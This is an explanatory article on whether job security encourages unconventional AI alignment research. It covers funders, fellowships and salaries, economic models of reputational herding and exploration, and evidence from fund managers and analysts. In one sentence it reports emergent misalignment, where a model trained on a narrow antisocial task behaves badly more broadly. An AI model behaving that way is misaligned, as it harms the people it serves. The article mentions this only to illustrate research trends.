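# Job security, tenure and unconventional research in AI alignment

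## Jobs in alignment research and what counts as unconventional work

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in a new way and measure whether it misleads its users less often. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as attempts to define what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. Alignment researchers work at universities, AI companies and nonprofit organisations, or live on grants without an employer. Some have a secure income until they retire, while others have funding for only a few months. Economists and sociologists of science have long asked whether a secure income makes researchers more willing to take up unusual problems,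 and whether insecurity pushes them towards work their colleagues and funders already approve of. The answer could matter a good deal in alignment, because existing methods are imperfect and better ones may lie outside the approaches now in favour.

The field is still small enough for one team to list its work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the group Arb Research, sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links into research agendas. An agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that a researcher or group pursues over years. There are about 70 agendas, according to the survey's *Methodology* page, and the field grows by around 20% a year. Work is unconventional if few others in the field study the same problem or use the same method.

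### Two projects compared

Sparse coding is among the most conventional kinds of alignment research. While a language model processes a sentence, it stores intermediate results as long lists of numbers. These lists are hard to interpret because one number may respond to several unrelated things, such as a French phrase and a line of computer code. A researcher doing sparse coding records many of these lists and trains a second, simple network to rebuild each one as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large dictionary. If this works, each pattern corresponds to a single recognisable concept. The researcher then looks at which texts activate a pattern, labels it, and strengthens or weakens it to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 44 outputs of this kind for the year to November 2025, more than for any other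 way of looking inside models.

A newcomer who picks such a project will find mentors, and reviewers who know what a decent result looks like. Sparse coding is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the field's appeal in a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

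Steven Byrnes starts from the possibility that future AI will learn in roughly the way a brain does, and asks what would make such a system care about people. Humans have innate social reactions, which Byrnes holds are produced by fairly simple circuits, roughly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants to find out what those circuits take in and put out, and then how a lifetime of learning builds moral feeling on top of them. Something similar could then go into an AI's reward function, the part of the program that scores outcomes so that the system learns to seek the good ones. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be too, provided somebody works out which code would give them good social motives, which nobody has yet done. Arb Research lists six outputs for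 this agenda and estimates that one to five people work on it. The work has no benchmark to beat, since the kind of AI it concerns does not exist, and few reviewers know enough about both neuroscience and machine learning to judge the argument.

The counts are rough and probably understate how common unusual work is. Arb Research acknowledges that its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about.

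None of this makes the brain project riskier, newer or better than sparse coding. A project's risk depends on how widely its possible results vary. Explaining a whole model part by part is a popular aim, but it may well fail, and researchers who pursue a popular aim also risk someone else publishing first. Proving a small theorem on a neglected topic may carry little risk, because the proof will almost certainly succeed and almost certainly go unread.

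A topic's novelty is also separate from how unconventional it is. Researchers recently found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it behave badly more broadly, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The survey already lists 17 outputs on this new topic, so it became conventional almost at once. By contrast, the question of how a self-modifying AI could keep the same aims goes back more than a decade, and it had four outputs in the same year.

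The number of people working on an idea doesn't show how good it is. People may neglect an idea because they overlooked it or because they examined it and found it weak, and popular ideas can be wrong too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and of associated grantmakers, Transformer reports. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work in the area. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as a whole as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. A computer scientist who took it up then was unconventional among computer scientists, whatever the topic, but the relevant comparison for career pressure inside alignment is with other alignment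 researchers.

### Who employs alignment researchers, and for how long

The table lists positions from most to least secure. In this field, a "laboratory" is a company that builds the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| Position | Usual commitment in 2026 | Who decides whether it continues | Evidence they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Until retirement | The university, which needs a serious cause to end it | Misconduct, grave neglect of duties, financial emergency |
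| Laboratory employee | No end date, and usually no guarantee | Managers and company leaders | Performance reviews, fit with company priorities |
| Nonprofit staff | No end date, but the employer's grants often run two or three years | The nonprofit's managers and, behind them, its funders | The person's work, and the organisation's output and reputation |
| Tenure-track professor | Five to seven years | Department, outside referees, university | Publications, referees' letters, grants, teaching |
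| PhD student or postdoc | Four to six years for a PhD, one to three for a postdoc | Supervisor and department | Progress on the thesis, papers, the supervisor's own funding |
| Fellow on a programme | Three to five months, sometimes with an extension | Mentors and programme staff | A research plan, a poster or paper, the mentor's opinion |
| Independent grantee | Often six to twelve months | A grantmaker, on a fresh application | A written plan, public writing, references |

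The middle of the order is debatable. A doctoral student with five funded years is promised income for longer than an employee of a nonprofit whose money runs out in two. But the student has to leave when the degree ends, however well the work goes, while the nonprofit can raise more. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spreads its risk across several funders. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its commitments for 2025 came from five principal supporters and others.

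Fellowships are less precarious than their length suggests, at least for fellows who meet the programme's expectations. MATS, a training programme based mainly in Berkeley and London, runs for about 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones, typically a research plan and a poster, and about three quarters of fellows continue (MATS, 2026). In its terms for early 2027, MATS says that more than 80% of those who apply are successful. The typical fellow can therefore expect closer to a year, but the extension depends on the endorsement of a mentor who helped to shape the project.

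The laboratories' own programmes have narrower aims. Anthropic takes fellows for four months and requires a project aligned with its research priorities. More than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers, and over 40% received full-time offers. OpenAI (2026) offers a programme of just under five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, names its own priority areas and expects a "substantial research output" by the end. It seems hard to fit into either programme a question that might need a year of work before anyone could tell whether it was worth asking.

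Independent grantees have the least job security and, on paper, the most freedom. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 2021 guide, the researcher John Wentworth described earning about $90,000 a year, spending a day on each grant application and setting his research agenda alone. He warned readers that they would have to write a lot to explain their strategy, because grantmakers fund plans they can follow or people vouched for by someone they trust. The main fund he recommended has since shut, as its managers announced in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

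### Three parts of job security

Job security is the chance that a researcher's income continues after a period without results that evaluators credit. It depends most obviously on how long the income is guaranteed. A researcher with three guaranteed years can get through a bad year, but even one bad month is risky for someone with only four months.

Job security also depends on how many other funders could evaluate the work. A researcher whose project one funder dislikes is fairly safe if several others would judge it afresh. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for small public grants, profiled 13 funders at the start of November 2026, of which six took general applications. The largest, Coefficient Giving, expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, more than the other twelve together, and it finds most of its grantees through its own research. The number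 of independent sources of money is probably smaller than six, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, also supplied nearly half of the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and contributed to a third funder, Lightcone Commons. Those two funders rely on panels of part-time evaluators, so they may judge a project differently from Coefficient Giving, but a researcher could not treat the six as independent chances.

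The last part is what the person could fall back on, whether savings or another job. Laboratory staff do very well here. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job advertisement from March, offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Someone who saved $100,000 a year for three years could then live for almost four years on $6,400 a month, which is what MATS fellows receive. Few doctoral students could build such a long runway (the time a person or organisation can continue on money already in hand), because the average stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, by Transformer's figures.

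Yet a well-paid job may leave a researcher little choice of problem. Anthropic tells applicants that it works as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" and values these above smaller and more specific puzzles. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that a large apparatus of policy, communications and legal staff vetted papers before publication, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one person's account. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers space for research without a commercial use but suspects that such space is harder to keep now. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI also dissolved two groups concerned with the safety of more advanced systems. A researcher in such a group might find another well-paid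 job within weeks but still lose the project. A tenured professor is closer to the opposite case, with a safe salary and a free choice of topic but without the computing power that experiments on the largest models require.

### Two claims about conformity

People who want more security for alignment researchers usually rely on two claims. The first is that newcomers face the strongest pressure to conform, because a researcher with a short record loses more when an unusual project fails than an equally able researcher with a longer one, and so attempts fewer such projects. The second is that security relieves this pressure, so the same person would attempt more unusual projects if they had a longer-lasting or safer income.

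The first could be true even if the second is false. Transformer describes a community in which funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, date one another and talk online mostly among themselves. If newcomers conform because everyone they admire thinks alike, a ten-year contract would not change much.

Comparing secure researchers with insecure ones will not show whether security changes them, because a gap between the groups could come from a treatment effect, meaning a change that security causes in a person, or a selection effect, meaning a difference in who seeks or obtains security. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year. It designed the programme so that residents could take "calculated risks without fear of unconventional outcomes". The programme also selects for experienced researchers who want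 a high degree of independence, and one of its three tracks admits only people who are founding a new agenda or organisation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a few years from now 60% of former residents do unconventional work, compared with 50% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place and 20% of alignment researchers in general. If those applicants resemble the residents in everything except the long funding, the Residency accounts for only 10 points of the 40-point gap between former residents and researchers in general, and the applicants' existing preferences account for the other 30. A lottery among the finalists would measure the Residency's effect more reliably, since only chance would decide who got a place.

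Selection can also hide a real effect of insecurity. EA Funds, a grantmaker that supports early-stage projects, argues that applicants who cannot get money in time may have to choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job. If cautious researchers leave, those still living on short grants are the ones who mind insecurity least. They may look bolder than professors even if insecurity makes each of them more timid than they would otherwise be. Funders also have a reason to care about more than the treatment effect, because a longer grant that changes nobody's choice of problem could still keep someone who works on an unusual problem in the field.

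## How insecurity makes unusual projects costly, above all for newcomers

A funder who knows little about a researcher has to judge ability from a handful of results, so each one matters a great deal. Economists say people have career concerns when they make choices now with a view to what future employers or funders will think of their ability. Bengt Holmström developed the standard model in 1982 and published its final form in 1999 as *Managerial Incentive Problems*. It describes company managers, whose wages depend on how employers competing to hire them judge their ability. A researcher who applies for a new grant every year is in a similar position, with funders in place of employers.

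### How far one result moves an evaluator's opinion

In Holmström's model, a person's output in each period is the sum of their ability, effort and luck. Evaluators see only the total. The person doesn't know their own ability either, and everyone starts with the same estimate of it.

1. The person decides how hard to work, and bears the cost of the effort.
2. Everyone sees the output.
3. Evaluators work out how much effort anyone in that position would have found worthwhile, and subtract it. Ability plus luck remains.
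4. Evaluators move their estimate of the person's ability part of the way towards this remainder, and base the next wage on the new estimate.

How far they move depends on how confident they already were. The model expresses confidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a precise estimate is one that is unlikely to be far out. Let h₀ be the precision of the initial estimate and hₑ the precision of a single result, which is high when luck plays a small part. The weight that evaluators place on the n-th result is then

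hₑ / (h₀ + n·hₑ)

Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected several slips in Holmström's algebra and found that the results did not change qualitatively. If h₀ and hₑ both equal 1, evaluators updating their estimate of a newcomer's ability give the first result a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the tenth 1/11. A first project that comes out two units worse than expected therefore lowers the estimate by one unit, while the same disappointment on a tenth project lowers it by 0.18.

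An early result starts with a large weight but loses it as more results arrive. After ten results, the evaluators' estimate is an average in which the initial guess and the ten results each count for 1/11, regardless of order. A failure in the first year does special harm only if somebody makes a decision about the person before the other nine results exist. Someone with guaranteed funding for ten projects would lose no more by failing at the first than at the last. A short record and a short grant are therefore a particularly bad combination, and alignment researchers early in their careers usually have both.

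Holmström himself was interested in effort. Extra output raises evaluators' estimate of a researcher's ability, so people with short records work hard. Evaluators expect this and allow for it, so the extra effort doesn't mislead them, but a newcomer who worked less would look less able than they are. As the record grows, each new result changes the estimate less and the incentive fades. Insecurity might make researchers timid, but it can also make them diligent, so a funder who removes it may lose some of that diligence.

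The advantage of a long record is smaller if ability changes over time, a case that Holmström also considered. Old results then become less informative, and the weight on a new result eventually stops falling. If the change in ability from one period to the next has a tenth of the variance of the luck in a single result, the weight settles at about 27%. Alignment may well be a field of this kind. Excellent work on the AI systems of five years ago is weaker evidence of someone's ability to work on present ones than equally old work would be in history or chemistry.

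When evaluators give a newcomer's first result a lot of weight, they magnify the effect of success as much as that of failure. If they reason correctly, their opinion of the researcher will, on average, be the same after the result as before it. A researcher who cared only about their average reputation would therefore be indifferent between a safe project and a risky one. Newcomers have reason to avoid unusual projects only if failure would hurt them more than success would help.

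### Why failing alone looks worse than failing in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers one such reason. In its model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each manager is either able or not, and neither knows which. Each has a private hunch about whether the investment will pay off, which contains some information if the manager is able and is noise otherwise. Evaluators see both decisions, later learn whether the investment paid off, and revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about these opinions.

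The result depends on the assumption that able people "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Able people therefore tend to have the same hunch, and to be wrong together when something happens that nobody could have foreseen.

Suppose Ana has joined a popular research agenda, and Ben, who privately doubts that it will work, is deciding whether to join too. Half of all researchers are able. Able researchers all have the same hunch about the agenda, while the others' hunches are as random as coin tosses. Evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that Ben is able. The table shows what probability they would assign if his choice revealed his hunch. Each column assumes a different probability that an able researcher's hunch is right.

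| What happens | Able researchers right 80% of the time | Able researchers right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben are both right | 65% | 62% |
| Ben is right and Ana is wrong | 53% | 40% |
| Ana and Ben are both wrong | 46% | 57% |
| Ben is wrong and Ana is right | 13% | 27% |

A lone error is so damaging because two able researchers never disagree in this example. If Ana and Ben disagree, at least one of them is not able, and the outcome suggests it is Ben. If both are wrong, evaluators can attribute the error to bad luck that would have misled two able researchers.

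Ben's doubt and Ana's confidence cancel out, so the agenda is as likely to work as not. In the column where able researchers are right 80% of the time, Ben can expect a reputation of 33% (the average of 53% and 13%) if he follows his own hunch. If he joins Ana and evaluators take this for his honest opinion, he can expect about 56%. So he joins, whatever he thinks of the agenda. Evaluators who see through this will learn nothing from his choice and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still well above 33%. Nobody else finds out that Ben had doubts. Scharfstein and Stein argue that such copying can be rational for the person who does it but wasteful for everyone else.

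Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This is true in the 60% column but not quite true in the 80% column, where Ben does slightly better by being right alone than by being wrong with Ana. If even able people are often wrong, being right is weak evidence of ability, and agreeing with others is stronger evidence. Much of alignment research looks more like the 60% column, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet and nobody can be very sure which approach will turn out to be correct.

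Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding generally arises even if able people's hunches are independent of one another. Suppose able researchers' hunches are independent and right 80% of the time. Ben can then expect a reputation of 45% whether he joins or stays out, but only because general opinion started out evenly divided about the agenda. If general opinion had given it a 60% chance of working, Ana's and Ben's hunches would still cancel, leaving the chance at 60%, and Ben could expect 48% by joining and 42% by staying out. He would join because he wants to be on the side that is more likely to be proved right. In a long enough sequence of people who decide in turn, somebody eventually starts to copy, whatever the initial odds.

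Ottaviani and Sørensen compare reputational herding with statistical herding, in which people who only want the right answer may copy others because several earlier choices can be better evidence than their own hunch. The two look the same from outside, but even a tenured professor with no career worries could herd for statistical reasons. Some of the crowding into popular agendas would therefore remain even if every alignment researcher had a job for life. How much depends on how many people joined because they thought the others were right, and how many because they were afraid of being wrong alone.

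### How the incentive changes over a career

Ben copies partly because he doesn't know whether he is able. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) models managers who may have private information about their own ability. Managers without this information still herd, but those with enough of it "anti-herd", going against others more often than the evidence they have justifies. People who trust their own judgement are more willing to act on it, so a manager can disagree with the crowd to look like someone who trusts his.

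People usually learn about their own ability over time, from failed drafts and private conversations that no funder sees. This should lead newcomers to conform too much and more experienced researchers to dissent too much. The later dissent is only partly encouraging for anyone who wants more unconventional research, because a researcher who picks a neglected problem in order to look confident may add variety to the field without choosing the problem well.

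Experienced managers may also herd less because less uncertainty remains about their ability. Chung (2017), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, draws this implication from both Scharfstein and Stein and Avery and Chevalier. In a more recent model, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a high reputation are less likely to follow others because they have more confidence in their own information and a bad outcome does them less harm. Tenure would reduce that harm, but it wouldn't give anyone better grounds for confidence. Dassiou (1999), in *The impact of signal dependence and own ability awareness on herding behaviour*, combined the two influences on Ben and found that they can have opposite effects. Herding increases if able people have the same hunches and decreases if managers know how able they are.

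Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reached the opposite conclusion about age, that juniors are too bold and seniors too conservative. The result for juniors reverses because the paper assumes that managers know from the start how good their own information is. Able managers learn quickly and respond strongly to what they learn, so a junior who wants to look like a fast learner exaggerates their private information and makes a large, distinctive bet. Seniors are conservative because evaluators watch them make repeated decisions about the same project. Changing course would mean admitting that their earlier decisions rested on poor information, so they carry on even when new evidence suggests that they should stop. In alignment, it is easy to imagine this conservatism in someone who founded an agenda ten years ago. The explanation for juniors seems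 less likely to apply, because someone six months into a first grant has rarely had enough feedback to know how good they are. It may fit people who arrive after a successful career in a neighbouring field.

### How a cutoff for renewal can produce caution or gambling

In Holmström's model, the market pays a slightly lower wage to someone with a slightly lower reputation. A grantmaker, by contrast, usually decides only whether to renew. It then makes no difference to the applicant how far above or below the cutoff a project falls.

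Suppose that the quality of a finished project follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that a funder renews any grant whose project turns out better than a fixed cutoff. A researcher expects to finish 1 unit above the cutoff. If the project has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of renewal is 84%. If it has a standard deviation of 2, it is equally good on average but much less predictable, and the chance is only 69%. The less predictable project would have to average 2 units above the cutoff to have an 84% chance. The researcher is therefore right to turn down some projects that are better on average, even without disliking risk itself.

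The incentive reverses for someone who expects to finish 1 unit below the cutoff. The predictable project gives them a 16% chance of renewal and the unpredictable one 31%, because when rejection is the likely outcome, a wider range of results raises the chance of reaching the cutoff.

Whether insecure researchers are timid or reckless therefore depends on how selective the next career stage is. A MATS fellow with the usual chance of an extension, about 75%, would reduce it to about 63% by swapping the planned project for one with the same average quality but twice the spread in possible quality. For someone with a 10% chance of a permanent job, the same swap would raise the chance to about 26%. Chung points out that fund managers have incentives both to take risks and to avoid them, because investors put large sums into the very top funds, but managers can lose their jobs when risks turn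 out badly. Chevalier and Ellison argue in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* that the pattern of dismissals gives young managers an incentive to be cautious.

But a risky project can be conventional, like the popular attempt to explain a whole model part by part. Unusual projects are also harder for evaluators to judge, which matters at least as much here as the risk.

An example using Holmström's weights shows what difference this makes. Funders start with an estimate of precision 1 and support anyone whose revised estimate is above a certain bar. They give a weight of 1/2 to the result of a standard project, which has precision 1, and a weight of 1/5 to the result of an unusual project they only partly understand, which has precision 1/4. A newcomer who starts half a unit below the bar has a 24% chance of getting over it with the standard project and a 13% chance with the unusual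 one. A researcher who starts half a unit above the bar has a 76% chance of staying above it with the standard project and an 87% chance with the unusual one.

Work that is hard to judge thus protects people whom funders already think well of and holds back those who still have to make a name. A newcomer below the funding bar wants a project that might succeed brilliantly in a way a busy grantmaker would recognise. A bold project on a familiar topic fits that description better than a theory of social instincts with no benchmark. This closely matches John Wentworth's warning that grantmakers fund plans they can follow.

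### What a secure job adds to the value of trying something new

A researcher who tries an unusual method also learns whether it is worth continuing. Manso (2011) models this in *Motivating Innovation* with a person who works for two periods and can use either a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new one with an unknown chance. Manso calls the first choice exploitation and the second exploration.

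Suppose a researcher wants as many successes as possible over two periods. A known method succeeds half the time. A new method either works 80% of the time or never works, and these two possibilities are equally likely. The table shows where the expected successes come from.

| Job and method tried in period 1 | Period 1 | Period 2, after a success | Period 2, after a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
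| Secure job, known method | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Secure job, new method | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Dismissal after a failure, known method | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dismissal after a failure, new method | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.72 |

With a secure job, a researcher who sticks to the known method expects 0.50 successes in each period, or 1.00 in total. The new method has an even chance of working, and if it works, each attempt has an 80% chance of success. Trying it first therefore adds 0.40 expected successes. A success proves that the method works, so the researcher uses it again, which adds 0.32 (40% of 0.80). The first attempt fails 60% of the time. The chance that the new method works then falls to one in six, so the researcher returns to the known method, which adds 0.30 (60% of 0.50). The total is 1.02, slightly better than 1.00, even though the new method was the worse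 bet in the first period.

If researchers are dismissed for failing in the first period, they lose whatever they would have achieved in the second. The known method now yields 0.50 expected successes in the first period and 0.25 in the second, since the researcher has only a 50% chance of still being employed, for a total of 0.75. The new method yields 0.40 plus 0.32, or 0.72. Dismissal removes 0.30 expected successes from the new method and 0.25 from the known one, because the new method is more likely to fail at the first attempt. This difference is enough to make the known method the better choice. The new method was worth trying because the researcher could return to the known one after a failure, and an insecure researcher can't do that.

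Manso derives a general condition for when a new method is worth trying. With the numbers in this example, a secure researcher should try the method if its initial chance of success is at least 38.5%, while a researcher under threat of dismissal should try it only if that chance is at least 41.7%. Insecurity therefore reverses the decision only for methods between these thresholds, such as the one in the example, which has a 40% chance. A researcher with a more promising idea should pursue it in either case.

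The effect of possible dismissal also depends on how long researchers can expect to continue if they survive the first period. If survivors can expect two more periods instead of one, and only a first-period failure leads to dismissal, the new method yields 1.04 expected successes and the known one 1.00. The extra period makes the new method the better choice again because the researcher has longer to use a successful discovery. The threat of dismissal therefore discourages exploration most when success brings very little additional time, as it does for an independent researcher whose reward for a good six months is another six months.

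Other people also benefit from a discovery, as Manso notes in discussing teams. Suppose ten researchers all use the known method, and all would switch if one of them showed that the new method worked. One person's attempt lowers the group's expected successes by 0.10 in the first period. It has a 40% chance of raising everyone's success rate from 50% to 80% in the second, which adds 1.20 expected successes. On balance the group gains 1.10, while the person who makes the attempt gains 0.02, even with a secure job. A funder who cares about the whole field should therefore want much more exploration than individual researchers would choose, whether or not their jobs are secure.

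### How to reward exploration without paying for idleness

Most of Manso's paper concerns what an employer should do about this when workers find work burdensome and could choose to do nothing. The best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for later success. In *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Manso explains that somebody who fails and then succeeds should earn more than somebody who does the reverse, and that even two failures may deserve more pay than a success followed by a failure.

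The example shows why. A researcher who uses the known method throughout has a 25% chance of succeeding and then failing, while one who tries the new method first has only an 8% chance, because a new method that has succeeded once will probably succeed again. A success followed by a failure therefore suggests that the researcher played safe. Failing and then succeeding has a probability of 30% for the researcher who tries the new method first and 25% for the one who doesn't, and the probabilities of failing twice are the same. An employer who can't see which method a researcher used can still infer something about it from the sequence of results.

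But a person who does no work will also fail twice. This is the problem of moral hazard, in which people who don't suffer the consequences of low effort may work less hard. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal can help or hurt exploration, because it discourages idleness but also encourages people to use conventional methods. Depending on which effect is larger, the best policy may be harsher or gentler than the one the employer would otherwise choose. The paper's abstract goes further and calls job security "essential" for motivating innovation, but the model supports this best for people who would work hard anyway. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, by Ederer and Manso, later tested the combination of tolerance for early failure and reward for long-term success in a laboratory, and the results favoured it.

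According to the abstract, timely feedback is also essential, and this condition may be harder to meet in alignment. Suppose the researcher in the example had a secure job but couldn't tell after the first period whether the new method had worked. They would have to choose the methods for both periods in advance. Using the known method twice would yield 1.00 expected successes, compared with 0.90 for trying the new method once and then using the known one, and 0.80 for using the new method twice. Without feedback, the researcher would therefore have no reason to explore, even with a secure job.

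Some unconventional alignment research comes close to this. Steven Byrnes, for example, can't run an experiment on brain-like AI that would show within a year whether his approach is right. He can get weaker feedback, such as whether the neuroscience holds up or whether a colleague finds a flaw in the argument. A researcher on a longer contract would have more time to collect this kind of feedback.

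### What the models leave out

The people in these models don't care which problem they work on, but real researchers often do, and some took up alignment because one particular question bothered them. In the two-period example, the insecure researcher loses only 0.03 expected successes by trying the new method. Anyone who found the new problem even a little more interesting would accept that loss. Manso's model includes something like this as a special case. If neither method is a burden to the researcher, the researcher's interests don't conflict with the employer's, and no special contract is needed.

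Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, might therefore make a researcher's choice of problem much less sensitive to insecurity than the models suggest. But a devoted researcher who takes the risk and fails still loses the grant. After enough failures, the people who chose unusual problems will have left the field, even though the threat of losing their income never changed anyone's choice of problem. Insecurity may also damage motivation. Ederer and Manso mention psychological research holding that performance-based rewards inhibit creativity. If so, a worried researcher might stay on the same unusual problem but have fewer good ideas about it.

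The models also leave out evaluators who can judge the reasoning behind a project. In Holmström's model, the market observes only a number, and in Scharfstein and Stein's, evaluators observe only a decision and its outcome. Someone who reads a research plan and talks to its author can often tell a sensible idea that didn't work from a poor one. For such an evaluator, failure is much weaker evidence of low ability, and a lone failure needn't look worse than a shared one.

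In the two-period example, suppose a funder keeps on a random selection of researchers who fail. The funder would have to keep at least 60% of them before the new method became the better choice, because this leniency also helps people who failed with the known method. If the funder can recognise people who failed at a well-reasoned attempt to do something new, and chooses only from that group, keeping 10% of the group is enough. This also gives less protection to people who aren't trying.

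MATS already relies on this kind of judgement when it decides on extensions. But good judgement is hardest to find for unusual projects, where it would help most. For example, few people could tell whether a failed project on the brain's social circuits was a good attempt, and those who could are likely to be working on the same problem and to have a stake in the answer.

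## Evidence from fund managers, analysts and experiments

Economists studying whether people with insecure jobs conform need to know how much each person's choices differed from their peers', how well the person did and whether they kept the job. They usually study finance because records of all three are available. Mutual fund databases list each fund's manager, its monthly returns and how it divides its money between industries. If a manager buys energy shares while everyone else buys bank shares, researchers can measure how unusual the choice was, whether it paid off and what happened to the manager afterwards.

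### Young fund managers in the early 1990s

Chevalier and Ellison studied 453 people who had sole charge of an American share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Counting each fund in each year separately gave them 1,320 observations. Because fund companies seldom announce firings, they inferred them from what managers did next. In 242 cases, the manager no longer ran the fund a year later. Chevalier and Ellison counted 38 of these as promotions because the manager reappeared in charge of more money. They counted the other 204, or 15.5% of all observations, as terminations because the manager either ran less money or disappeared from the database. Some of these people must have left by choice, but few were retiring, since only four of the 98 who disappeared were over 60.

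Poor returns increased the risk of losing the job most for young managers. A manager of average age, about 44, who did ten percentage points worse than average in a year was about 7 points more likely to lose the job. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. Among managers who matched the market, age made no clear difference. One would expect this pattern if companies were still assessing young managers, as in Holmström's model. Chevalier and Ellison acknowledge that one would also expect it if older managers had become hard to remove. Young managers had the same reason to worry under either explanation.

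Beating the market by a wide margin also did little to protect young managers' jobs. For managers under 45, each percentage point by which they trailed the market raised their chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point by which they beat it lowered that chance by only 0.3. A young manager who wanted to keep the job therefore had good reason to stay close to the market.

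Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether companies penalized managers for unusual portfolios even when the returns were the same. The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, of how much the chance of termination changed when a portfolio was one standard deviation further than average from the typical fund of its type.

| What was unusual | Age 35, trailed the market | Age 35, beat the market | Age 45, trailed the market | Age 45, beat the market |
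|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Amount of risk unrelated to the market | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| Exposure to the market as a whole | +3.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

Only three of these estimates (4.5, 5.5 and 2.7) are statistically significant, and all three concern managers who did badly. The evidence that companies punished young managers for succeeding unconventionally is therefore weak. There is clearer evidence of an extra penalty for failing unconventionally, but it was smaller than the penalty for failing at all. A manager in their mid-thirties had roughly a 15% chance of losing the job after an average year, roughly 30% after a year ten points worse than average, and roughly 34% if the portfolio in that bad year also had an unusual mix of industries.

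Companies may have imposed this penalty to avoid upsetting customers, rather than because of what they inferred about a manager's ability. Customers who buy a growth fund expect a certain kind of investment and may be upset to find that they own something else. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after criticism of his heavy bets, first on technology shares and then on cash and bonds, although the fund had beaten 80% of growth funds in 1995. A research funder might react similarly to a grantee who drops an approved plan for a more unusual one, but need not if the grantee proposed the unusual plan from the start.

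Younger managers did behave more conventionally. A manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm, and the differences on the other two measures were 12% and 11%. These gaps are fairly small, and age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only 8% to 10% of the variation in how far managers strayed from the norm.

Chevalier and Ellison also mostly compared younger managers with different, older ones, and the two groups may have differed in boldness from the start. Firing bold young managers should have weakened their result by leaving a tamer group of older ones. But the managers who survived may have been the most able, and companies may have given them more freedom for that reason. Unlike firings, promotions slightly favored boldness when it succeeded. Young managers who beat the market with an unusual mix of industries were about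 2 percentage points more likely to be promoted, though that estimate is shaky because the data include only 38 promotions.

### Analysts and economic forecasters

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and their accuracy can be checked within months. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, even when their accuracy was the same. This result is harder to explain away than the one for funds, because a forecast doesn't put a customer's money into an unexpected industry.

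Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often, as one might expect of people who want to see what others think first. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) reports that boldness increases with an analyst's experience, past accuracy and employer size. A good record seems to give analysts some freedom to disagree, although they may also have better reasons to do so.

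Employers don't punish every kind of disagreement. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. When an analyst's own firm had helped to sell a company's shares, accuracy mattered less and optimism more. Alignment researchers at AI companies may well find that some unusual conclusions are more welcome than others too.

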